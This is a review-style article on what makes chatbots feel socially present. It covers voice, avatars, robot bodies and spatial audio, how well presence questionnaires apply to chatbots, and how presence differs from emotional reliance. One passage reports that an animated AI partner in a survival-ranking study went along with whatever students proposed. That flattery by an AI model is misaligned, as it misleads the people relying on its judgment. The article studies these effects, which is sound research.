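When people talk to each other, meeting in person usually produces the most social presence and text the least, as the 1976 ranking of media predicts. The ranking also places video above telephone, but fewer than half of the experiments that compared the two found a detectable difference. Companies have added voices, faces and bodies to chatbots in roughly the same order as the ranking. The evidence on chatbots is weaker, because most of the experiments are small and many change several things at once.

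### Which cues raised presence before language models

Oh and colleagues collected 233 findings from 152 studies and counted how often each feature raised presence, lowered it or had no detectable effect. They did not average the effect sizes because the studies measured presence in too many different ways. Their counts show how often a feature raised presence but not by how much, and some of the null results probably come from studies too small to detect an effect.

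Nine of the experiments on their list compared text with voice, video or an animated figure, and text scored lower in seven. In one, Bente and colleagues had 150 people pick the best of six job applicants. Those who did it by text chat felt less presence than those who used audio, video or avatars. Time seems to matter too, as Walther predicted. Cortese and Seo found more presence in person than online after a 20-minute discussion of the news, but Francescato and colleagues found no difference between students who took a two-month seminar series online and students who took it face to face.

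Once people can hear each other, adding more cues helps less reliably. Video produced more social presence than audio alone in only four of nine experiments, and in two of those four the participants had a visual task, such as sharing photographs. Immersive virtual reality beat a desktop screen in two of ten. Oh and colleagues suggest that presence stops rising automatically once a medium passes some threshold. Better sound helped in all three studies that tested it, and touch helped in nine of ten. However, most of the touch experiments had people move an object together, a task where touch would be most useful.

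How a figure on screen behaves affects presence more consistently than how realistic it looks. Von der Pütten and colleagues found that a computer-controlled character felt more present if it nodded at the right moments. Pan and colleagues found the highest presence scores for a virtual speaker whose whole face blushed after a mistake. Photographic realism sometimes raised presence, sometimes lowered it and sometimes had no effect. Garau and colleagues found that a realistic-looking avatar raised presence if its gaze was also realistic, but a simpler-looking avatar did better when the eye movements were crude.

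The result for text may not apply to chatbots, because participants in seven of those nine experiments were communicating with a human. The two experiments that used a program had conflicting results. Appel and colleagues, with 90 participants, found more presence with an animated figure than with text. Jin, with 48 participants, found that a virtual assistant in an Apple shop felt less present when it spoke than when it wrote, though this depended on how much people cared about the product.

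### Text against voice

The largest experiment on voice is *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), in which 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90 used a simulated language model. Some only read its answers, and others also heard them. Those who heard speech attributed more human qualities to the system and rated its information as more accurate. With that many participants, the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it concerns anthropomorphism, which differs from social presence because people can think a satnav sounds human without feeling that someone is with them.

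A smaller experiment with a real conversation found no such advantage. In *Speaking or Writing*, Holmberg, Sikström and Riveiro (2026) randomly assigned 107 people to a mental health assessment with a chatbot that either typed or talked. The 62 participants without ADHD anthropomorphized the two versions about equally, while the 45 with ADHD tended to anthropomorphize the talking version less. The two versions also took different amounts of time to reply, so Holmberg and colleagues could not attribute the result to the voice alone.

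The null result for the 62 participants is weak evidence against an effect. If half of them used each version, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. It could therefore have missed a worthwhile effect of voice.

Enjoyment doesn't clearly favour voice either. In the two experiments in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, average enjoyment was lowest for the voice-based agent. But participants only watched or listened to what were supposedly someone else's searches, which is not much like talking to the agent themselves.

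### Adding a face or a body

To find out what a face adds to a voice, researchers need to change only the face. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes a way to do this with a commercial voice assistant. An avatar moves in time with the assistant's audio, and the experimenter can switch it on or off without altering the voice or the replies. This isolates the effect of the face better than most existing comparisons do.

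Wang, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *To Embody or Not*, had 20 students imagine that their plane had crashed and rank the items worth salvaging, first alone and then with an AI partner. One partner communicated only in text, and the other was an animated middle-aged man who answered aloud. Both ran on the same language model, with nearly the same instructions. On a seven-point scale, the students rated the text partner as more competent (4.26 against 3.54). They also rated it as more sociable (5.18 against 4.82), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Seventeen students found the text partner useful for the task, compared with eight for the animated man.

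The animated man always helped with a crash in the desert and the text partner always with one in the snow, so the students may simply have found the desert problem harder or less enjoyable. Their comments suggest another explanation. Six complained that the animated man went along with whatever they proposed, compared with two for the text partner. Wang and colleagues suspect that people mind flattery more when it comes from something with a face.

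A larger experiment had mixed results. Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric (2026), in *Talking surveys*, randomly assigned 80 people in the UK to answer survey questions from either a lifelike video avatar or a text chatbot. The avatar group gave more detailed answers but was no more satisfied. That group also spoke instead of typing, which alone could explain the extra detail. Neither this experiment nor the one in Singapore gives a presence score, so they show only that a face doesn't reliably improve people's impressions.

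There is stronger evidence that a physical body makes a chatbot feel more present, at least in a single meeting. In Biswas and Murray's *Does Embodiment Still Matter?*, 32 people talked to a Pepper robot and to a laptop, both of which spoke aloud and used the same language model. The participants rated the robot higher as a social entity and felt more connected to it. The p-value for the first rating was 0.002, so a difference at least this large would arise in about two of every thousand experiments if the body had no effect. In a standard paired test with 32 people, that p-value corresponds to an average difference of about 0.6 standard deviations of the gap between each person's two ratings.

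The participants also rated the robot's replies as more relevant, although the same model produced both sets of replies. The robot's body may have made the words easier to follow. A general liking for the robot could also have raised every rating, especially since Pepper is much more novel than a laptop.

In other comparisons, a physical body didn't consistently increase social presence. *Multiple-agent promotion in a grocery store* reports no significant difference in social presence between physical and virtual agents, with around two dozen people in each group. In two older experiments that Oh and colleagues list, with 32 people each, a physical robot felt more present than its on-screen version when people could touch it, but less present when they couldn't. This suggests that the effect of a body depends on what people can do with it.

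### A voice that moves around the room

Sound can also suggest that a chatbot has a body. In *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents*, Cheng, Bloch and colleagues (2026) tested whether people wearing headphones would feel that an unseen agent was in the room with them. The 24 participants each sat on a swivel chair and had four three-minute conversations with a voice version of Google's Gemini, on topics such as a recent holiday or a favourite show.

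The experiment used a two-by-two within-subjects design, so every participant had all four kinds of conversation, in varying orders. In two of them, the voice sounded like an ordinary phone call. In the other two, it seemed to come from a particular place in the room and to move about. Cameras tracked the participant's head so that a voice on the left stayed where it was when the person turned towards it. The researchers also added movement sounds to one conversation of each type: footsteps, rustling clothes, pouring water, typing and the click of toy blocks, as if a colleague were moving around while chatting.

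After each conversation, participants answered five of the six Networked Minds subscales, leaving out behavioural interdependence, and rated how much they liked the agent. The table shows partial eta squared, the share of variation in the ratings that a change accounts for after removing the other effects in the analysis and stable differences between people. Here it equals F ÷ (F + 69), where F compares the variation the change produces with the variation left over. For the effect of the moving voice on co-presence, F was 12.66, so partial eta squared was 12.66 ÷ 81.66, or 0.16. By convention, 0.06 is a medium effect and 0.14 a large one.

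| Rating | Voice placed in the room | Movement sounds added |
|---|---|---|
| Co-presence | Higher (0.16) | Higher (0.16) |
| Attentional allocation | No reliable change | Lower (0.23) |
| Message understanding | No reliable change | Lower (0.11) |
| Affective understanding | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Affective interdependence | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Likeability | No reliable change | Lower (0.10) |
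| Social attraction | No reliable change | Lower (0.09) |

The movement sounds made people feel more strongly that the agent was there but less strongly that it was listening. An overall average would have combined the gain with the losses. The mirrored items showed a similar split within co-presence. The sounds clearly raised people's own sense of being with the agent (0.23), but they had a smaller effect (0.05) on the sense that the agent was there with them, and that effect could have been due to chance.

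In their abstract, Cheng and colleagues attribute the loss of attention to both the movement sounds and the placement of the voice in the room, but in the questionnaires it was linked only to the movement sounds. In the interviews, though, reactions to the moving voice were mixed. Thirteen participants said that it made the agent seem present in the room, and four described turning to look at it. But five found the movement disorienting or distracting, and seven had trouble telling exactly where the voice was.

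Thirteen participants also said that the sounds made the agent seem distracted. One felt that it was in the same room but "distracted from what I was doing and trying to multitask". The language model had no information about the movements that the sounds implied, so it kept chatting over the sound of papers being stapled. People exchanged about 20 fewer words in conversations with the sounds, out of an average of 404, and ranked those conversations lower in preference.

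The study ran 45 tests on presence alone, scoring five subscales in three ways each and testing every score for three effects. The main results for co-presence and attention would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests, but the result for message understanding would not. The participants were young adults from a university community, and nearly half had spent less than five hours with voice agents. Someone who hears footsteps from the same AI companion every evening might stop noticing them, or come to find them comforting.

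### Why extra cues can backfire

People can be distracted by their surroundings as well as by the agent. In *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026), people followed an AI system's spoken instructions to repair a circuit with real wires. They rated its social presence at 4.09, compared with 5.55 in an earlier online version where participants dragged wires across a screen, but found it just as helpful. People who are handling connectors and trying to remember instructions may have little attention left for the system itself.

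*Toward User-Mediated Self-Repair in Ubiquitous Robots Through Goal-Oriented Agentic AI* (2026), a companion paper, offers a different explanation: fear of a live current made people judge the system more cautiously. The participants may also have differed, since these were separate studies. The companion paper calls the effect on presence negligible, at 0.06 standard deviations, but that can't be right, because a gap of 1.46 points would be that small only if the standard deviation were about 24 points.

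An agent can also look too human. The *uncanny valley* is the idea that something almost human but slightly wrong is more disturbing than something only moderately humanlike. Some people had this reaction to Krajcovic and colleagues' video avatar. In an older experiment by Nowak and Biocca, with 134 people, participants felt the most presence with a moderately unrealistic image, and less with a very humanlike image or no image. *Wait for It* (2026) attributes this result to people expecting realistic behaviour from a realistic face and being disappointed.

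That explanation fits Garau's finding about gaze, and it implies that the penalty should shrink as animation improves. But it isn't a general rule. In Gong's study of 168 people, presence rose as virtual agents looked more human. Much of the evidence on the uncanny valley comes from pictures rather than conversations. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of how eeriness affects trust, includes 14 studies that used still images of robots but only two with chatbots and two with voice-only agents.

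Adding a voice can also make a chatbot feel less present. Ehret, Schüppen and colleagues (2026), in *Objectifying Social Presence*, found that synthetic voices and poor lip synchronization lowered the social presence of animated agents. The voice also needs to suit the words. Lee and Nass had 80 people listen to online reviews, and presence was higher when the personality conveyed by the voice matched the personality conveyed by the words. A companion that offered condolences in a cheerful voice would create a mismatch that text avoids because it has no tone of voice.

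Speech also makes delays more awkward, because a pause of a second or two is normal in a typed chat but can sound like hesitation or a bad connection in a spoken conversation. Krajcovic and colleagues' participants complained about the pauses before the avatar replied. In typed chats, Gnewuch and colleagues found that a short pause could even raise presence among people new to chatbots.

### Closeness in plain text

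A chatbot can also seem closer or more distant without any change of medium. Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026), in *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, ran two experiments on this. In the first, 163 people typed to a chatbot for eight minutes about anything they liked. The researchers either instructed it to be warm and empathetic, instructed it to be factual and unemotional, or left it on its default settings. People felt closer to the warm version than to either of the others, and rated it more humanlike and more empathetic. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, reports that the default version scored about the same as the factual one.

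The second experiment, with 158 people, also varied the questions the chatbot asked. Some people got small talk, while others got personal questions from an exercise psychologists use to make strangers feel close. The warm style again produced more closeness. The personal questions increased closeness only indirectly. People who got them revealed more about themselves, those who revealed more felt that the chatbot understood and cared about them, and those who felt understood felt closer to it.

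The evidence is stronger for the effect of warmth than for that chain, because Telari and colleagues could not randomly assign how much people revealed or how understood they felt. A talkative person in a good mood might score high on all three. Dolan also points out that the participants were mostly young Italians who each had one short conversation.

Closeness is not the same as social presence, which Telari and colleagues do not report. But other experiments suggest that the content and manner of a conversation affect presence as well. In a study of 171 people, Kang and Gratch found that a virtual counsellor felt more present when it disclosed a lot about itself than when it disclosed little or nothing. Park and Sundar found that an online customer service agent felt more present with an emoticon than with a picture, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that richer cues always create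 more presence.

Kroczek, May and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of persona and conversational task on social interactions*, cite a finding by Ahmad and colleagues that extraverted chatbots produced more social presence than less extraverted ones. In their own experiment, they kept the medium constant and changed the personality. Forty-six students met a man in virtual reality who had the same face and voice for everyone. His instructions described him as sociable and talkative for half of the students and as reserved for the other half. Students who met the sociable version liked him more and found him more realistic. He could also speak for up to three sentences at a time instead of two, so part of his advantage may have come from saying more.

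Researchers disagree about whether warm text works as well when people know that a program wrote it. In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn had 801 people share good news with a partner. The partner's supportiveness affected how people felt afterwards, but their belief about whether it was a chatbot or a human did not. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert et al. (2026) studied 492 people in text conversations. In emotional conversations, people felt closer to AI than to human partners, but only when they thought the AI was human. The two studies measured different things, and it may be easier to enjoy a program's congratulations than to feel close to it.

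There is less evidence on memory, even though remembering past conversations is a main feature of AI companions. In *Remini* (2025), friends, relatives and partners shared memories with each other through a chatbot. One participant said that it "actively listens to our conversation and remembers everything", and another compared it to "a mutual friend". These comments suggest that being remembered contributes to presence, but they don't separate the effect of memory from that of the chatbot's empathetic replies. Many participants also said that the chatbot faded into the background once they were absorbed in talking to each other.

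## Can surveys written about distant people be used on chatbots?

When someone fills in a presence questionnaire after a telephone call, the score reflects how close a real person in another place seemed. A chatbot conversation doesn't connect the user to a person in another place.

ISPR's *Presence defined* describes presence as a failure to fully acknowledge technology's role in an experience. On a phone call, this means forgetting the equipment and being aware only of the other person. In a chatbot conversation, the other party is the technology, so users can't look past it to someone else.

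When one partner is a chatbot, researchers also lose the chance to check each partner's answers against the other's. The chatbot could fill in a questionnaire, but its answers would just be more generated text. The loss is substantial because half of the 36 items in the Networked Minds measure concern the partner's side of the conversation.

### Lee's argument that presence needs no real person

The main argument for using the questionnaires anyway comes from the definition of presence in Kwan Min Lee's *Presence, Explicated* (2004). Lee defined it as a state of mind in which people experience virtual things as if they were actual ones, whether through the senses or not. In social presence, these things are social actors, including virtual versions of real people, such as a friend's face on a video call, and artificial actors that don't represent a real person. Because the experience need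 not involve the senses, a text-only chatbot also qualifies.

Other definitions are just as broad. Harms and Biocca require only "a perceived entity", and the encyclopedia entry *Presence Theory* (2017) explicitly includes artificial social entities.

The argument supports applying the concept of social presence to chatbots, because social presence is a feeling and people can have feelings about things that aren't there, such as ghosts. But a researcher can agree that users feel a chatbot's presence and still doubt that a particular survey item, such as "I could tell how (my partner) felt", is a good way to measure it.

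Lee's definition also leaves open what it means to experience a chatbot as an *actual* social actor. If it means as a person, someone who feels comforted by what they firmly regard as a machine experiences little social presence. If it means as any kind of conversation partner, nearly everyone who gets a sensible reply experiences some. The same users would therefore rank differently under the two readings.

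Presence questionnaires also measure several things at once. Cummings and Wertz (2022) analysed existing measures and found distinct constructs in them, including how much the other party stands out, whether it seems to be an actor at all, whether it seems to share one's location, and how well the two sides understand each other. Nobody doubts that a human partner is an actor, so scores for human partners differ for other reasons, but chatbot users may disagree mainly about whether the chatbot is one. A telephone call and a chatbot could therefore both score 5 for quite different reasons.

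### Sorting the items

One way to check which questionnaire items still work for chatbots is to replace "my partner" with "the chatbot" and consider what each item could mean to a user who thinks the chatbot has no feelings or awareness. "I remained focused on the chatbot" keeps its original meaning. "The chatbot could tell how I felt" changes meaning, because such a user can only be describing replies that suited their mood. "I was sometimes influenced by the chatbot's moods" makes sense only if the chatbot has moods, which this user doesn't believe.

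The table sorts the 36 Networked Minds items in this way. A few could reasonably go in a neighbouring column.

| Subscale | Keeps its meaning | Changes its meaning | Presupposes an inner life or surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-presence | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Attentional allocation | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Message understanding | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Affective understanding | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Affective interdependence | 1 | 2 | 3 |
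| Behavioural interdependence | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **16** | **13** | **7** |

The two subscales about emotion are the least suited to chatbots, since only two of their 12 items keep their meaning. Someone studying emotional reliance would most want to use these subscales.

Items with a false premise can distort scores as well as confuse people. Three of the items on affective understanding are about the partner's feelings: "I could tell how (my partner) felt", "I could describe (my partner's) feelings accurately" and "(My partner's) emotions were not clear to me". Suppose a user thinks all three are nonsense when applied to a chatbot and marks 1, for strong disagreement, each time. The third item is negatively worded, so researchers reverse its score, turning the 1 into a 7. The user's average is then (1 + 1 + 7) ÷ 3, or 3.0. Harms and Biocca's students averaged only 3.72 on the full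 subscale after talking to a person, so a user who rejects the idea that chatbots have feelings could appear to read them nearly as well as the students read a person's.

The behavioural items, by contrast, keep their meaning, but some are true of almost any chatbot. One is the statement that the partner's behaviour was often in direct response to one's own. Most chatbots do nothing except respond, so nearly every user should agree strongly. An item that everyone answers the same way can't help explain why some users become reliant and others don't.

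The item "(My partner) was easily distracted from me when other things were going on" assumes that the partner has surroundings, but for a chatbot nothing else is going on. Some other questionnaires include items about being in the same room, which raise a similar problem, although a voice that seems to move around the listener, as in the headphone experiment, gives people something to judge. A user can also provide the setting. One Replika user told interviewers that he took his companion for walks in the park on his phone and that "she's there", but added that it still wasn't the same as holding hands with a human being.

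### What users think they are rating

That man took part in the study reported in *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 204 people who used Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week and interviewed 30 of them. The findings suggest that even the word "it" in a questionnaire can be ambiguous.

A Replika user might be rating the app, the language model that writes the replies, or a character with a name and a face. One woman kept two Replikas, a friend and a mentor, and the mentor counselled her about her relationship with the friend. If a researcher asked her how present "Replika" felt, she would have to pick one or average the two. To avoid this problem, Manoli and colleagues told people with several Replikas to answer about the one they interacted with most, and let participants choose to see their own name for the chatbot in the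 questions.

Naming the character in a survey doesn't specify which model is behind it. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, many ChatGPT users complained, and the company temporarily restored it. They still had the app, so they evidently missed the way the old model talked. Researchers who collected presence scores for "ChatGPT" before and after the change would have been comparing two different partners under one name.

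Users may also answer as if the chatbot were a person without believing that it is. Manoli and colleagues call a common form of this "bounded personhood", in which people form deep attachments to a chatbot but don't credit it with real human qualities. In the survey, Replika users rated their love for the chatbot at 6.62 out of 10 on average. Their average rating for whether it was a person was 3.49 on a seven-point scale, a little below the midpoint.

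In the interviews, one ChatGPT user doubted that the chatbot was alive but was reluctant to delete the app because "it feels like a person". Another described ChatGPT as "something in-between" a tool and a human. Most of those with mixed beliefs said the conversations felt real while they were happening, and that this seemed impossible only when they stopped to think. Their questionnaire answers might therefore depend on whether they responded straight after a conversation or the next morning.

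The same high rating can come from people in different states of mind. Some users mean it literally. Among the Replika users, 27% thought that AI was already sentient, as did 9% of the ChatGPT users. Others feel that someone is there without believing it. Still others may be playing along, at least in part. The man who walked in the park considered himself married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with her, but he kept this make-believe separate from real life.

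Presence researchers wouldn't see the gap between feeling and belief as a flaw. ISPR's *What is presence?* gives an example of presence in which people treat agents and robots "as if they were living social entities even though we know they're not". On that view, as-if answers are a legitimate measure of the feeling. But a high score doesn't show that the user thinks the chatbot is a person. Asking separately about how the conversation felt and what the user believes would prevent that misreading.

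Manoli and colleagues interviewed heavy users who volunteered to talk about their chatbots. The interviews show that bounded personhood exists, but not how common it is among occasional users of AI companions.

### The same words under two labels

Kleinert et al. tested how much people's ratings depend on what they think they are talking to. German university students answered a series of questions by text and read a partner's answers to the same questions. The partner seemed to be replying live, but the answers were prewritten, half by six students and half by Google's PaLM 2 language model in the character of six invented students. Participants then rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from separate to heavily overlapping.

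In the "deep-talk" version, the questions covered topics such as one's most treasured memory. The researchers told some participants that their partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of which had written the answers. The table shows average closeness. The figures in the first column are reported in the paper, and those in the second are approximate, derived from its overall averages.

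| Who wrote the answers | Participants thought: human | Participants thought: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.85 | about 3.7 |
| AI | 4.48 | about 3.7 |

The AI's answers produced more closeness than the human ones when participants thought a human had written them, but this advantage nearly disappeared when the answers were labelled as AI. The paper's title describes this pattern as AI outperforming humans "only when labelled as human", but the evidence for "only" is weak. That claim requires the AI's lead to be reliably larger under the human label than under the AI label, and the p-value for that comparison was 0.155. If the label had no effect on the lead, a difference at least this large would occur about 15% of the time. In small talk, where all participants thought their partner was human, the AI had no lead.

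A simpler, better-supported result is that, across both kinds of answers, people felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI (3.72 against 4.17), a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also wrote shorter answers. But closeness still rose by about one point during the conversation, even among people who thought they were talking to an AI.

Part of the drop may come from the odd set-up, in which participants who expected an AI read that it was 25, lived in a particular place and was studying for a degree. The drop might have been smaller or larger if the AI had described itself as an AI. The circles also use a single picture to measure closeness, which isn't the same as social presence. Still, the experiment shows that the same text can get different ratings depending on who people think wrote it, so researchers need to record what their participants believed.

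The experiment also offers evidence on whether high survey scores merely reflect fluent writing. To roughly measure self-disclosure, Kleinert et al. used a program that counts words about the self, emotions and other people. The AI's deep-talk answers scored higher on this measure than the human ones, and participants felt closer to partners whose answers scored higher. The correlation was 0.24, so word choice, measured this way, accounted for about 6% of the variation in closeness.

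Clear writing can be expected to raise social presence scores somewhat, because articulate people are often easier to feel close to as well. This becomes a problem when an item measures little besides clarity, such as "It was easy to understand", on which a well-written instruction manual would also score well. If a company releases a model that writes more clearly, its average on such items could rise without anyone feeling more accompanied. Researchers can guard against this by measuring clarity separately and checking whether presence scores still differ between chatbots that people find equally clear.

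### How to validate a questionnaire for chatbots

None of these problems rules out using the older questionnaires, but researchers should first check how chatbot users interpret the items. Interviews are a natural place to start. A user might give "it understood my feelings" a 6 and explain why. The interviewer would then ask what the user took "it" to be, whether they were thinking of one conversation or the past year, and what would have made the rating a 3. Researchers who write questionnaires about human communication already do something similar. *Creating a Social Presence Measure* describes focus groups that discussed draft items before anyone ran a factor analysis.

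The factor analysis then has to use answers from chatbot users, because items that belong together for human partners may not for chatbots. Items can fail even when a survey is adapted to a setting closer to the original. *Supplemental Data on the Networked Minds Survey* describes a version customized for virtual reality. The researchers removed three items before their analysis, one of them because it correlated at 0.87 with another and so added almost no information. With chatbots, the items might split into what the user did and what the chatbot did, rather than into the six original subscales. Researchers should choose the items with one group of users and confirm the choice with another, which Harms and Biocca did not do.

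The next step is to find out whether people who type to a chatbot and people who talk to one interpret the survey items the same way. Agreement with "It was easy to understand" depends on the wording in a typed chat, but in a spoken one it also depends on the accent, speed and sound quality. People who talk to a chatbot while cooking may say they were easily distracted because of the cooking rather than the chatbot. In a spoken chat, "warm" can also describe the tone of voice as well as the relationship.

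Measurement invariance is evidence that a scale works the same way in two groups, so that their scores can be compared. Researchers test for it with a model of how each person's rating arises:

rating = intercept + loading × presence + error

The loading is the number of points an item's rating rises for each extra point of true presence, and the intercept is the average rating when presence is zero. Suppose an item about warmth has a loading of 0.8 in both groups, but an intercept of 1.0 for text users and 1.5 for voice users, who are partly rating the pleasant voice. If both groups feel presence at a level of 4, text users will give the item an average of 1.0 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2, and voice users 4.7. The researcher may well conclude from this half-point difference that voice increases presence, even though both groups feel the same amount.

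To check for this, researchers fit a series of increasingly strict models. The first requires only that the same items belong to the same factors in both groups. The second also requires equal loadings, which must hold before researchers can compare correlations, such as the one between presence and loneliness in text users and in voice users. The third adds equal intercepts, which must hold before they can compare averages. If the model fits noticeably worse at some stage, at least one item works differently in the two groups. A common rule of thumb is to look for a fall of more than 0.01 in the comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit. Researchers can then look for the item responsible and either let it differ between the groups or remove it.

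A questionnaire also needs a retest, in which the same people answer again after a week or two. If little has changed in between, their scores should be similar. The overlapping circles do well on this test, with a correlation of 0.86 between scores two weeks apart, as Kleinert et al. note. Retesting is more complicated with chatbots than with friends because the company may update the model between the two tests. Researchers would need to record the version, or they might mistake a real change in the chatbot for an unreliable scale.

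Lastly, survey scores should correspond to something people do. *Gaze Behavior as an Objective Measure to Assess Social Presence* proposes measuring eye movements, which suits a video call or an animated companion but not text. Politeness would probably be a poor measure, because most of Manoli and colleagues' interviewees said "please" and "thank you" to their chatbots even when using them for tasks. The length of people's messages is more promising. In Kleinert et al.'s experiment, people who wrote more also felt closer to the partner, with a correlation of 0.26, although message length also depends on how talkative someone is.

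### Questionnaires built for artificial agents

Researchers have also often written new questionnaires instead of adapting old ones. Fitrianie and colleagues reviewed six years of papers from a leading conference on virtual agents and found 89 questionnaires in 81 studies. About three-quarters of the questionnaires appeared in only one paper. The Godspeed questionnaire for robots is better known, but it covers qualities such as how humanlike, likeable and intelligent a machine seems, which are closer to anthropomorphism than to social presence.

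More than 100 researchers contributed to the Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire, which was an attempt to replace this patchwork. It covers 19 aspects of people's experience with an agent, from usability to trust, in a long version of 90 items and a short one of 24. People respond on a scale from −3 (disagree) to 3 (agree). Researchers insert the agent's name, and the items avoid mentioning any particular body part, way of communicating or task, so the same wording can work for many kinds of agent. A few items still fit a robot better than a text chatbot, such as one about whether the agent's physique is right for its role.

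Some of the items avoid the problem of false premises. A sceptical user can reject the claim "[The agent] experiences emotions", whereas "I could tell how it felt" presupposes that the agent has feelings. Other items in the questionnaire still make that assumption. In one, people rate whether the agent's moods influence them, and another is about how the agent's emotions and their own change in response to each other.

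The three items on social presence are that the agent has a social presence, that it is a social entity, and that the user has the same social presence as the agent. This wording can at least apply to a program, but many people won't know the technical term "social presence", and it's hard to know how an ordinary user would interpret the third item.

Fitrianie and colleagues tested the questionnaire more thoroughly than most researchers do, by having experts judge which items fitted which definitions. The experts matched the social presence items to the right definition 93% of the time, but they also matched them to another definition 25% of the time. That was the highest rate of confusion for any part of the questionnaire, though within the 30% limit the researchers had set.

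They then had 1,066 people rate 29 agents. The three social presence items had an alpha of 0.67, slightly below the usual minimum of 0.70. If social presence and loneliness had a true correlation of 0.30, the measured correlation would be about 0.23 with a loneliness scale whose alpha is 0.90. Experts' predictions of which agents would seem socially present correlated at 0.71 with the ratings. Factor analyses of groups of related items also fitted well, and the researchers repeated this with new people and new agents. They could not get a single model of the whole questionnaire to run.

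The raters only watched 30-second videos of somebody else using the agents, so their ratings are weak evidence of what it is like to confide in a companion for months. The researchers also chose not to test whether the questionnaire can detect change in a person over time, because they considered that less important for agents than for illnesses. That test would be needed before using the questionnaire to study whether growing presence comes before growing loneliness. The researchers did not retest the same people or test for invariance between text and voice.

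In a second project, which filled part of the gap, 666 people rated agents they had used themselves. The data are from late 2023 and appear in *Establishing Reference Points for Artificial Social Agent Evaluation* (Fitrianie, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2026). An agent's total score is the sum of its averages on all parts of the questionnaire and can range from −72 to 72. A dog, included for comparison, scored 30. ChatGPT scored 0, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored −30. Siri and Alexa scored 3 and 4, compared with 13 and 10 in the video studies. The people and the dates differed, but the drop is a reason not to treat ratings from watching an agent as equivalent to ratings from using one.

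Natural appearance and ease of use count towards the total as much as social presence does, so the total is not a presence score. A Roomba vacuum cleaner scored −6, well above ELIZA, and in the video studies a fish scored 32, higher than any artificial agent.

Neither project provides a benchmark for companion chatbots. In the second, the researchers wanted at least 64 raters for each agent, but only 41 of the 1,253 people they screened had used Replika in the previous six months. The agent most like a companion chatbot in either project is Samantha, the fictional AI in the film *Her*, whom people rated after watching a 30-second clip.

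## Is feeling a chatbot's presence the same as relying on it emotionally?

Social presence is a feeling people have during a conversation, whereas emotional reliance is a pattern of need that lasts for weeks or months. People in the headphone experiment could report presence after three minutes with an unseen voice, which is too little time to come to rely on it emotionally.

Someone who repeatedly feels a chatbot's presence doesn't necessarily come to rely on it emotionally. They might feel strongly that it is keeping them company every evening for a year, and still read a book instead when the service goes down.

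### Each without the other

A driver might try a voice chatbot on a long journey, find it remarkably like having a passenger, talk to it for two hours and never open the app again. She would score high on almost any presence questionnaire, even though she doesn't need the chatbot for anything.

Suppose a man types his worries to ChatGPT every night before bed. He thinks of it as a tool and has no sense that anyone is there. He gets restless when it is unavailable, and he has twice tried to stop using it and failed. He would score low on social presence but still fit the definition of emotional reliance.

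The second case may be fairly common. *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in which users often relied on chatbots for stability, but the bond rested more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection.

Hours of use don't show whether someone relies on a chatbot emotionally. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can go with casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central role in managing one's emotions. Enjoyment is also a poor guide, because people can like something less even as they want it more. In an experiment by Kirk and colleagues, 23.4% of participants showed this pattern, according to *When the market asks no price*. But about 25% would show it by chance if wanting and liking each rose or fell at random.

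Distress at losing a chatbot is more central to emotional reliance, but it can have more than one cause. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when a company updates their companion's personality. After Replika removed erotic role play, users on a Reddit forum described grief, anger and a sense of loss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to withdrawal but notes that they don't amount to a diagnosis.

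Grief and withdrawal are different, however. The Replika users still had the app, so many of them were probably missing a particular character or relationship. Offering a substitute would be one way to tell the two apart. The man who types his worries at night would probably be content with any competent chatbot, but someone mourning a particular companion would not.

Psychologists define attachment more strictly than people do in everyday speech. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, lists its four functions: a person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them when distressed, uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and feels distress when separated from them. Emotional reliance overlaps with seeking comfort and with separation distress, but a secure base is supposed to make people more independent. Strong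 attachment to a chatbot would not by itself show loss of control, just as a child's secure attachment to a parent is not addiction.

### Anthropomorphism, attraction and one-sided bonds

Several other concepts, including anthropomorphism, fall between briefly feeling that a chatbot is company and having a lasting need for it. Social attraction means liking the chatbot as a social partner and wanting to spend time with it. A parasocial relationship continues between conversations, as when a television viewer feels that a newsreader is an old friend.

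Feeling a chatbot's presence could be an early step towards relying on it emotionally. A user who finds a chatbot present and humanlike might come to like it, form a bond with it, turn to it for support and end up needing it. *Effects of attractions and social attributes on peoples' usage intention* uses a survey to test part of such a sequence. In its model, people who find a chatbot attractive feel more of a parasocial connection to it, which makes them feel more supported. Feeling supported is in turn associated with more "media dependence" and a stronger intention to keep using the chatbot.

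In communication research, media dependence often means relying on a medium to meet one's goals, as people once relied on newspapers for the weather forecast. Such dependence need not involve distress or loss of control. The model also treats parasocial interaction and support as stages in a process, but survey answers can't show which came first. A person might first need support and only later come to like the chatbot.

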